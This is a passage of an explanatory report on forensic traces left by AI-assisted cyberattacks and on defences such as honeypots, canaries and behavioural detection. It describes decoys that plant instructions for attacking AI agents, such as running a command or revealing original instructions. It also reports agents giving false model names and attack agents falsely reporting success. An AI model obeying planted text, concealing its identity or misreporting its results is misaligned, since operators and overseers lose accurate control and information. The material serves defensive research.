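Investigators can also get chat records from the provider. heise online's *Precedent*, citing Forbes, describes the first known order requiring OpenAI to give American authorities a user's data and prompts, in a case about the administrator of a darknet site. Account details may link a prompt to a name, but it will be the wrong name if someone has stolen the account.

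Prosecutors have used AI conversations as evidence in non-hacking cases, mostly to show what a suspect was thinking. ABC 17 News reports that Florida prosecutors charged Hisham Abugharbieh with two murders and cited questions he had allegedly asked ChatGPT about putting a person in a rubbish bag and how anyone would find out. In the trial over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, prosecutors showed that the defendant had generated images of fire and asked the chatbot why he was always angry. AInauten's *Prosecutors used ChatGPT logs as evidence in the Palisades fire trial* reports that the jury split ten to two in favour of the defence and the judge declared a mistrial.

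The split does not show how the jurors weighed the conversations, because they also had other evidence. But many people who never start a fire ask why they are angry, so the question has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Muneeb Akhter's question about the logs was far stronger evidence because it referred to the deletion.

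## What can network defenders do with the traces?

A trace that helps explain a known attack may be useless for detecting new ones. A prosecutor can spend months on a single chat record, but network defenders have to judge thousands of files and logins every day, nearly all of them harmless.

### Why authorship marks make poor alarms

A security product that raised an alarm for every script with numbered steps, tutorial-style comments or emoji would also flag scripts that office workers and system administrators now have AI models write. Such an alarm might have worked reasonably well when few people used AI to write code.

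A hypothetical company has 1,000,000 scripts on its computers, 100 of them malicious. The marks appear in 60 percent of the malicious scripts and 30 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All scripts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Scripts with the marks | 60 | 299,970 |

The product would flag about 300,000 scripts, of which 60, or 0.02 percent, would be malicious. The marks double the odds that a script is malicious, but only from about 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. An analyst who spent one minute on each flagged script would need 5,000 hours, or roughly three working years, and would still miss the 40 malicious scripts that have no marks.

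Far more accurate tests have the same problem. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) gives the example of a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of having it.

A mark can work well for detecting malware if harmless files almost never contain it. Arctic Wolf reports that NyxStealer, the password stealer that went through six generations, uses a working folder called "nyx-local". If a name like that appeared in 5 of the company's malicious scripts and 10 of its harmless ones, the product would flag 15 scripts, a third of them malicious. But the rule would find only one family of malware, and it would work just as well if a person had written all the code.

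### How existing defences coped

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) tested whether malware connected with AI gets past ordinary defences. The researchers gathered 405 samples from public collections, published research and their company's own analysis system, then searched customers' records for them. Only 12 had appeared on customers' protected computers. The researchers had seen the rest, about 97 percent, only in test and research settings.

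Many of the 405 were demonstrations. Some ransomware directed payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money, and some attack tools were set to attack only the computer they ran on. Other samples came from companies testing their own defences, or were conventional malware that used an AI product's name. Samples like these may also help explain Arctic Wolf's much larger count.

Palo Alto Networks' products raised alerts for all 12 samples, using methods that also catch conventional malware. The most widespread sample, a fake recipe finder, reached more than 50 organisations. Its valid-looking digital signature at first made it seem legitimate. The products flagged it because few programs in the organisation had the same signer and because the file's contents looked almost random, which is often a sign of compression or encryption.

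This evidence is encouraging but limited. The records end in June 2025, before the agent-run attacks of 2026. Palo Alto Networks also sells the products it credits. Products that missed one such file in five would still catch all twelve about 7 percent of the time. Seven of the twelve were versions of FunkSec's ransomware, so they were not twelve independent tests, and some of the others had only an AI theme. The researchers started from malware that somebody had already recognised, so they could not have counted a file that everyone had missed.

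### Detecting what malware does

A better reason to expect existing methods to work is that malware has to perform certain actions no matter who wrote it. A password stealer has to open the place where the browser keeps passwords and send the contents somewhere, and ransomware has to change a large number of files. Security products can watch for these actions without any information about the author, an approach called behavioural detection.

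Arctic Wolf ran some of its AI-assisted samples in a laboratory and recorded them scheduling themselves to start again later, using PowerShell in unusual ways, hiding code inside other programs and contacting control servers at regular intervals. The company's products blocked most of the samples before they ran and detected suspicious actions by others. Arctic Wolf is also a vendor, but anyone can check its reasoning that a new program doing the same job as older malware will leave many of the same signs.

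Behavioural detection also raises false alarms, because administrators schedule tasks and copy thousands of files. Products therefore look for several unusual actions together and compare them with what is normal for that computer. There are fewer unusual actions to detect when an intruder logs in with a stolen password and uses legitimate programs, as the attacker in the Huntress case did with s5cmd. Defenders then have to notice an account connecting from an unfamiliar place or suddenly listing every computer on the network.

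Defenders may also have little time. The AI agents that Google investigated took thousands of credentials in under six hours, so responding to an alert the next morning could be too late. Defenders can't tell from any of this whether the operator understood the attack, but they can disconnect a computer without knowing that.

### Where the marks still help

Authorship marks are more useful to analysts who search malware collections. A false match in a collection wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but one that triggers an automatic block on a working network could stop a company's payroll. Arctic Wolf used its YARA rules this way to find files worth studying by hand.

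Marks can also help analysts group files. The deepseek_rootkit worm kept its log in a file named after DeepSeek and used the same prefix for its modules, so an analyst who found one part could search for the rest. Analysts can then study one file in depth and apply what they learn to the others in the group. A shared AI style is not enough to group files.

Third, defenders can use the marks to decide which suspicious files to examine first. Suppose that behavioural detection narrows the invented company's million scripts to 1,000, of which 90 are malicious. If the marks are as common in each group as they are in malicious and harmless scripts generally, 54 of the malicious scripts and 273 of the harmless ones have them. About 17 percent of the marked scripts are malicious, compared with 5 percent of the unmarked ones. An analyst who starts with the marked scripts will at first find malware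 about three times as fast as one who starts with the unmarked scripts, but shouldn't skip the unmarked ones, because 36 of them are malicious.

### What responders can do during an incident

Once defenders know that someone has broken in, signs that the intruder lacks understanding can help them predict what the intruder will do next. An operator who can't repair a failed exploit will probably leave a well-defended system for an easier one, as Amazon's FortiGate attacker did. The easier system may belong to the same victim, such as a forgotten test server or a subsidiary's network, so responders should check those next. Installing patches and replacing stolen passwords also hinder an expert, so responders lose little if the prediction is wrong.

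Responders can also look up the internet addresses from their logs in Shodan or Censys, search engines that catalogue computers connected to the internet, to see whether the attacker left a server exposed. Such a server may hold a list of what the attacker took and the names of other victims. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which the attacker left session logs and settings exposed. Unit 42 learned from them that the attacker was using a DeepSeek model with an agent program called Hermes Agent. Responders should involve the police or a specialist before going beyond a public search, since entering a criminal's computer may still be illegal.

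An attacker who runs a coding agent on a victim's server may leave the session logs there, as in the OALABS case. Responders should copy these logs before cleaning the machine, and do so quickly because the agent may automatically delete old ones. They should also protect the copy, because it may contain other victims' passwords. If the victim's staff use coding agents, responders should assume that the intruder has taken their login files and cancel the access tokens in them.

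In a ransomware attack, the victim should find out whether anyone can decrypt the files before considering payment. Sicarii's ransomware discarded the key its operators would have needed to decrypt the files. A specialist can identify the ransomware family and version from the malware and the ransom note, then check whether researchers have found a similar fault.

Criminals often offer to decrypt a few files as proof, but with VECT's ransomware this would have worked only for small files. A victim who asks for proof should therefore include a copy of a large file of the kind the business most needs, if it contains nothing sensitive. Keeping the malware and the encrypted files is also worthwhile, in case researchers later find a way to recover the files.

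### The danger of underrating a clumsy attacker

An intrusion can be serious even if the responder finds a broken script. Arctic Wolf believes that attackers who write such scripts keep asking AI for new versions, and if so, a working one may follow within hours. The attacker in the FortiGate case could not adapt an exploit but still took over Active Directory at several organisations.

Defenders may also misjudge the attacker from the script. Hive0163, the experienced ransomware group, used the mediocre Slopoly backdoor in a network where it already had several other backdoors. A responder who removed only Slopoly would have left the group with access to the network.

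Even when the intruder is a novice, others may be able to get in the same way. If a beginner could guess a password, a more capable criminal could have guessed it months earlier and left fewer traces. Responders should therefore base their effort on what the intruder could reach. They may spend some extra days on a novice, but a second attack can follow if they underestimate someone who has copied every password in the company.

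### Decoys that expose AI agents

Defenders can set up a honeypot, a decoy computer with no real purpose, rather than wait for an attacker to leave useful traces. The Honeynet Project did this in 2000 to study intruders. Honest people have little reason to log in to a honeypot, so false alarms are much less of a problem than with marks in scripts.

Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research adapted the idea to AI agents in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. They set up decoy servers at ten internet addresses, gave them sensitive-looking names and planted instructions for AI models in the login message, in files and in the output of common commands. One instruction was to run a meaningless command before doing anything else. If the visitor complied, another was to state its original instructions. The researchers also timed the replies, because their own test agents usually answered within 1.7 seconds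 and a person needs several seconds to read and type.

| Visitor | Follows a planted instruction? | Replies within 1.7 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bot | No | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | No |
| AI agent of 2024 | Often | Usually |

Speed alone can't identify an agent, because most ordinary bots replied just as fast. The instruction separates agents from bots because an agent acts on the English text it reads, while a conventional web crawler ignores it (Trent, 2026, *Let's Build Together*).

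In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions and 8 possible AI agents, or about one in a million. One visitor followed a planted instruction and replied in a median of 1.7 seconds, though it never revealed its original instructions. Another also followed an instruction but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person, so at least one of the eight may have been a false alarm. The count would also have left out any agent that ignored the planted text.

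Recent agents are much harder to catch this way. Pasquini and colleagues had five models attack a decoy containing a planted request to name themselves. In 30 runs, no agent gave its real name, every one recognised the request as an attempt to manipulate it, and many also said the machine was probably a trap.

The researchers had far more success when they made the question look like a routine part of connecting. Their decoy service offered valuable passwords but opened a session only for visitors that entered their model's name in a technical field. The same five models gave their real names in 14 of 15 runs. The researchers call such decoys shibboleth traps, after the biblical word whose pronunciation revealed where a speaker came from.

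In larger tests with 15 models, agents gave at least one false name in 32 percent of runs, usually that of a retired model. Pasquini and colleagues ignored retired models and obvious placeholders and took the first name that remained. The decoy also required agents to write short texts, such as a maintenance log entry, and a classifier compared the wording with samples from known models. The researchers identified the right model in 90 to 92 percent of runs when they used the name if there was an acceptable one and the wording if there wasn't. With the wording alone, they were right in only 45 to 54 percent.

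The wording matters more if the operator tells the agent to lie about its name. In a smaller test with six models, the researchers instructed the agents to give a false name. The agents gave the correct name in only 8 percent of runs, but their wording still identified the model in 77 percent.

A separate decoy identified the harness, the software that carries out the model's commands. Some harnesses partly hide passwords before the model sees them, so a password that comes back shortened suggests which harness altered it. Others differ in how long they wait for an answer. The researchers used these clues to identify the right harness out of four in 92 percent of runs.

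A victim who knew which model the attacker used would have a better idea of which provider to ask for records. But every visitor in these experiments was an AI agent, so the results don't show how often the decoys would misclassify a person or an ordinary bot as an AI agent. The results also provide no information about what the operator understands.

A decoy also has to be convincing. *Honeyval* (2026) compared rule-based decoy websites with ones run by AI models. Attacking agents recognised the rule-based decoys in the great majority of cases. The AI-run decoys fooled them much more often and kept most of them busy for longer.

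### Fake passwords and false alarms

Defenders can plant canaries inside a real network. These are fake passwords or keys that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. The security company Tracebit, which sells canaries, ran 951 AI-driven attacks on a test network in Amazon's cloud. Of the agents that gained administrator powers, 95.9 percent had touched a canary before their first critical action, and the median time to first touch was under two minutes. Telling agents that there might be decoys cut full takeovers from 20 percent of runs to 3 percent.

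Other traps try to stop or delay the agent. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposed ways to exploit AI agents' limited memory, including traps that keep them going in circles. Tracebit later put a short text inside a canary to trigger the attacking model's guardrails, and reported that Claude Opus 4.8's full takeovers fell from 93 percent of runs to none. This should work less well against a model without guardrails.

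Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes nine further traps, which the company tested on seven models in 773 runs. One was a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys, and Tracebit found that some agents left those targets alone as a result. Townsend's *'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (2026) reports that the traps reduced successful attacks by up to 91 percent and made a success 23 times as expensive.

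In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used decoys to divert attackers to an isolated copy of a website. Once a visitor responded to a decoy or attacked a part of the site that the defenders had predicted, the system sent all of that visitor's later requests to the copy. In 40 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 broke into the real site 26 times without this defence and 5 times with it. The attack tool ARTEX went from 20 successes to none, though only 31 of its defended runs were valid. Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but only on the copy. The researchers did not test whether simply blocking the visitor would have worked as well.

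ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine 30 times across 120 defended tasks, which included a second set of websites and a version with extra defences. In five of those reports, it also called something else a decoy. An operator who can't check such a report will believe that the attack succeeded. If somebody later tries to use the fake secret, the defenders learn that nobody on the attacking side had noticed it was fake. But the operator may simply not have checked, as with the cryptocurrency thefts that ARTEX's agents wrongly reported.

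In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) found that a decoy helped detect an attacker but gave no more protection than fixing the security flaw. An agent using a small AI model attacked a web service that leaked a real key, and it copied the protected records in all 20 sessions. After Ghifiardi closed the leak, the agent failed in all 20. Replacing the real key with a fake one also prevented every theft, and it exposed the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. In an earlier test, an agent had ignored decoys placed near the real leak and gone straight to the working key, which suggests that decoys work best in places an attacker has to look.

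Legitimate AI agents can fall for the bait too. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but used one that seemed to have leaked, and the system cut it off. Roh and colleagues had better results with a harmless program that followed links around their websites. Their system flagged it as suspicious in 2 of 117 runs and never classified it as a confirmed attacker. But the program did not log in, search or upload anything, so real visitors might trigger more false alarms.

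At a company with many agents, even rare mistakes could cause enough false alarms to hide real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a company ran 1,000 agents a day and one in 1,000 used the fake key by mistake. It would get about one false alarm a day, perhaps for months before a real intruder appeared. Ghifiardi recommends short, reversible blocks that affect only the client that used the key. In the tests, a block lasted 15 minutes, which gives staff time to find out whose agent it was.

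## Do the traces fade as attackers and models improve?

Many of the mistakes that expose novice operators were made by an AI model and not caught by the operator. Better models make fewer of these mistakes and more careful operators catch more of them, so these traces could become rare. A malware project from late 2025 is an early indication of how far the traces could fade.

### VoidLink

In December 2025 Check Point Research found a few samples of VoidLink, unfamiliar Linux malware still in development. It gave an attacker long-term control of cloud servers and came with 37 plugins for jobs such as stealing passwords and wiping logs. It looked for security products on each machine and worked more slowly where someone might be watching. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), published on 13 January, described its makers as developers with great expertise in several programming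 languages and the inner workings of operating systems. The company thought a coordinated team had probably worked on it for months.

A week later Check Point Research published a very different account. The developer had left a server directory of source code, planning documents and test results open to the internet. The plans, written in Chinese, divided more than 30 weeks of work among three teams. But the earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and a test report from 4 December recorded a working program of more than 88,000 lines. Check Point Research concluded that the teams existed only in the plans. One person had probably directed TRAE SOLO, a coding agent from the Chinese company ByteDance, which wrote the plans and almost all of the code.

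The developer may have had a head start, however. The agent started from a small existing program, and Cisco Talos later found VoidLink victims dating back to September 2025. Talos thinks those victims were attacked with version 1.0, while the leaked plans describe version 2.0. If so, the developer would have learned much of what the second version had to do from building and using the first.

### What the leaked plans added

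AI assistance can leave traces in the code itself. On 16 January, Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) put the probability that AI had helped write VoidLink at 70 to 80 percent from the code alone. The debugging messages had exactly the same format in every module, and some template data contained the name "John Doe", a common placeholder in AI output. Sysdig's figure was a judgement, not a measurement, but leaked plans that Check Point revealed four days later confirmed that AI had been used. Check Point (2026) therefore went too far in concluding that AI leaves no traces in the code, and that analysts learned of its part in VoidLink only through the developer's carelessness.

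Other analysts found more traces once they knew that AI had written the code. *VoidLink: Dissecting an AI-Generated C2 Implant*, by the security company Ontinue, examines a compiled copy whose start-up messages have numbered phases. There are two phase 5s and no phase 7, as might happen if a model wrote the parts in separate conversations. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* describes source code for the part that hides the malware. The code includes a redundant comment explaining that a three-line loop performs decryption, and a list of changes that reads like a series of requests to a chatbot.

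The leaked plans were still far better evidence. They showed how much of the work AI had done and how quickly. They also showed that the team was probably one person, which nobody had worked out from the code.

Ontinue took the leftover messages as a sign that the developer had barely checked the code. Elastic's material suggests otherwise, at least for the part that hides the malware. The material included ten successive versions of a program for concealing network connections and copies compiled for particular versions of Linux, so somebody had tested this part on real systems and kept improving it.

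The code is also weaker evidence of the developer's skill than it first appears. Sysdig attributed the precise Chinese comments and detailed knowledge of Linux to a human expert, but Elastic attributed much of the Chinese commentary in the same component to the model. A model that can write such code can also explain it in Chinese, so the way the developer organised the work is better evidence of skill than the comments.

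### Working from a written specification

The developer used a method that professional programmers also use with coding agents, called spec-driven development. The AI first helps to write a detailed description of the program, and only then writes the program. For VoidLink, the work went roughly like this:

1. The developer gave the agent general aims, notes on the design and some existing code.
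2. The agent turned these into a full design and a plan, with rules for writing the code and tests that each part had to pass.
3. The agent wrote the program in short blocks of work called sprints.
4. After each sprint, the developer had a working version to test and could return to it if the next sprint went wrong.

A program made this way is less likely to contain features that exist only in name, because the agent has to show that each one passes a test. But a test can catch only the faults it was written to detect. The photo-sorting script could pass a test that every photograph ended up in the list, even if it had put them in the wrong order. An operator who doesn't know that the order matters depends on the model to test for it.

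Most criminals who discuss AI on forums don't work like this. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), they ask for malware as if typing a search query. Some asked openly available models for long lists of tools, including ransomware, password stealers and phishing kits. The digest points out that more capable people leave far fewer traces on open forums, so the forums probably make criminals' use of AI look less advanced than it is.

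### An expert user or a better model?

Check Point Research attributes VoidLink's quality to the developer's security knowledge and disciplined method. This agrees with Cisco Talos's finding that advanced users achieve far more with AI than novices do. But VoidLink's developer also had a paid commercial tool, while many of the forum users were trying weaker models on their own computers. We can't tell from one success which of these differences mattered most.

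An experiment by Check Point Research suggests that the documents supplied much of the expertise needed to produce VoidLink. The researchers gave the leaked specifications to the ordinary version of TRAE, and as the model worked through the sprints, it produced code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. The researchers were experts themselves, but they did not have to design the malware again. A detailed specification can therefore pass one person's expertise to another, as a ready-made attack tool could in 2000. An investigator who sees only the resulting code could mistake the specification writer's skill for that of the person who used it.

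Elastic goes further and argues that someone who understands the ideas behind this kind of malware but couldn't program it from scratch can now build it by working back and forth with a model.

There is also evidence that better models help people who have not become more expert. At the start of 2026, a seller of attack tools complained on a forum that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". By November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had named "cheap, capable open models" as one reason attacks had become cheaper. Criminals may have learned to use the models better in the meantime, but the models had also improved a great deal. The OALABS attacker had already broken into 14 companies with vague prompts and older models.

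Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving novices and experts the same task with an old model and a new one. Suppose 10 percent of novices and 60 percent of experts succeed with the old model, while 70 percent of novices and 90 percent of experts succeed with the new one. The gap would have shrunk from 50 points to 20, so the user's skill would matter less for that task but still matter.

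### Why careless operators fill the published cases

VoidLink's developer left a directory open, and many of the other operators in the published cases also exposed servers. Investigators could study these operators in such detail only because they were careless. Given this selection bias, the cases don't show that people who attack with AI are generally careless.

Suppose that 1,000 people attack with AI, half of them novices, and that investigators can study only those who leave a server open.

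| | Novices | Experienced operators |
|---|---|---|
| All operators | 500 | 500 |
| Operators who leave a server open | 50 (10%) | 10 (2%) |
| Careless operators among those investigators can study | 50 of 50 | 10 of 10 |

Every operator in the published cases would be careless, although 90 percent of novices had protected their servers. Novices would account for about 83 percent of the cases but only half of all operators. If experienced operators left servers open as often as novices did, the novices' share of cases would fall to 50 percent with no change in who was attacking. An investigator can't tell from the published cases alone which of these situations is real.

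Check Point Research raised the same problem when it asked how many other advanced malware frameworks had been built with AI but "left no artifacts to tell".

Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, avoided part of the bias by searching the internet for the control panels of AI attack tools, including those that required a login, as most did. Snorre still found more than 20 open Cairn panels that were probably malicious, and many that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers. If professionals also expose their clients' weaknesses this way, an open panel is weak evidence that its owner is a novice.

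None of the malicious panels showed obvious signs of a state-backed group. Snorre assumes that such groups know how to secure a panel. That is plausible, but a search of open panels can't test it.

### What an unbiased sample would need

Researchers would have to choose cases in a way that does not depend on the operator's mistakes. They could take a random sample of intrusions from the records of insurers, police forces and companies that help victims, and include attacks by skilled operators and attacks without AI. One group of analysts would judge each operator's skill from independent evidence, while another recorded the traces without knowing that judgement. Otherwise, an analyst who had seen a clumsy script might rate the operator a novice and then count the case as evidence that clumsy scripts reliably indicate novices.

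Even this sample would leave out intrusions that nobody noticed. It could also contain too few small cases if overloaded security companies accept the largest ones first. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some companies can't keep up with the rise in attacks, although not all agree.

Banned accounts, such as the 832 in Anthropic's study, include only users who were caught, so they can't reliably show how often attackers run commands that fail or write broken code. Researchers could measure those rates by recruiting people of known ability to attack a test network and recording everything they leave behind. Such a test would reveal less about carelessness, because volunteers have no criminal identity to hide.

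The sample would also have to be fairly large. If 10 of 100 sampled novices left a server open, the true rate could reasonably be from about 4 to 16 percent.

### Traces from the model and traces from the person

Better models should affect some traces much more than others.

| Trace | Main source | Likely effect of better models |
|---|---|---|
| Code that cannot run | Model's error that nobody tested | Much rarer, because an agent can run the code and fix it |
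| Features that exist only in name | Model's error that nobody noticed | Rarer, except where no test covers the fault |
| Repeated failed commands | Operator or weak agent | Much rarer |
| Tutorial-style comments | Model's habits | Uncertain, because training could strengthen or weaken the habit |
| Exposed server | Operator and the tool's default settings | Small, unless the agent checks for it |
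| Reused name or email address | Operator's past | None for what is already public |
| Goal that makes no sense | Operator's judgement | Small, unless the model questions the goal |

VoidLink fits this division fairly well. Its code worked but still contained patterns typical of the model, while the open directory was a person's mistake. At least one plugin was an exception. It was meant to gain further privileges on Linux machines, but somebody had compiled it for a Mac, so it would not have worked.

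The Cairn panels show that an operator can also have sensible goals and poor operational security. The most active group that Snorre found, which used Chinese, had more than 1,100 attack projects on 14 panels. Its instructions listed online shops that software had already confirmed were real and could take orders. The group had prepared carefully to steal from shops, but it left all of this work where anyone could read it. Another operator's instructions gave full access to the server that held the stolen data.

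An open panel results partly from how the software is designed. If the makers of an attack tool required a password by default, one update could remove this trace for thousands of operators without any of them learning more about security.

A trace can become rarer without becoming weaker evidence. In an earlier invented example, 30 percent of novices and 10 percent of other operators left a certain mistake in their code, for a likelihood ratio of 3. If better models reduced those figures to 3 and 1 percent, the ratio would still be 3, but investigators would find the mistake in a tenth as many cases. If both groups left it 1 percent of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the mistake would no longer help identify a novice.

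### Could an agent also supply operational security?

Some of the traces will probably fade. Agents already do the routine work of looking for exposed servers and leaked passwords for defenders, and they could do it for attackers. VoidLink automatically adjusted its level of caution on each victim's machine, so its operator did not have to know which security products were dangerous. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report used agents to watch for detection.

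But the operator still has to want this help or choose a tool that provides it. VoidLink's stealth protected the malware on victims' machines but not the developer's own server. An agent also creates new evidence as it works. TRAE automatically saved files containing much of the developer's original guidance, and the developer apparently copied them to the server with the source code. According to Check Point Research, the planning documents were unusually revealing because AI writes such thorough documentation.

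An agent also cannot take back what an operator has already made public. Nexus Zeta's request for help with Mirai would still have led investigators to his forum account, no matter how good the malware was.

### The autumn of 2026

Attackers adopted much more capable tools within a few weeks that autumn, which makes the period a rough test of whether the traces are fading. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 25 September an attacker set AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites. These were the Cairn attacks, which cost about $50 per success. They reached about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, and the attacker did no further work after starting the agents. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Forlini that such attacks were becoming more common mainly because the models had improved at programming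 and at using other software.

On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities being found, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the increase affected several sectors and that attackers were automating more of their work.

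The November statements may be compatible, because victims take time to report attacks and the NCSC may have been counting different things. Investigators had also just learned what to look for. Snorre began searching for open panels after Gambit described a server running Cairn in September. Better detection could therefore explain some of the rise, though probably not all of it.

One of the best signs of a novice, an inability to learn from failure, seems to be fading. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that the new attack tools learn instantly from their failures, which the FortiGate attacker described by Amazon could not do. The tools are also noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. Defenders can use the noise to recognise an attack by ARTEX, but it reveals little about who is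 behind the attack because, the FBI has warned, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

Investigations published since September mostly describe different traces rather than fewer. Investigators have read agents' false reports of success and the goals that operators typed into control panels, and Snorre saw new open panels appear within days. But none of these investigations compares how often novices made each kind of mistake before and after September, so they can't show how fast the older traces are disappearing.

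A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggests that little of the operator's skill may eventually be visible. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the institute had built, although it contained no planted flaw. On 1 December the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

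A model that succeeds in a test may still fail against a real company, whose staff may notice an intruder and respond. But if models can break into a network on their own, the person who starts them may not need any hacking skill, and a novice and an expert who set the same goal could leave identical logs. An investigator would then have to look outside the victim's network for signs of the novice, such as whose account was used to pay for the model and what that person later tried to do with the access.
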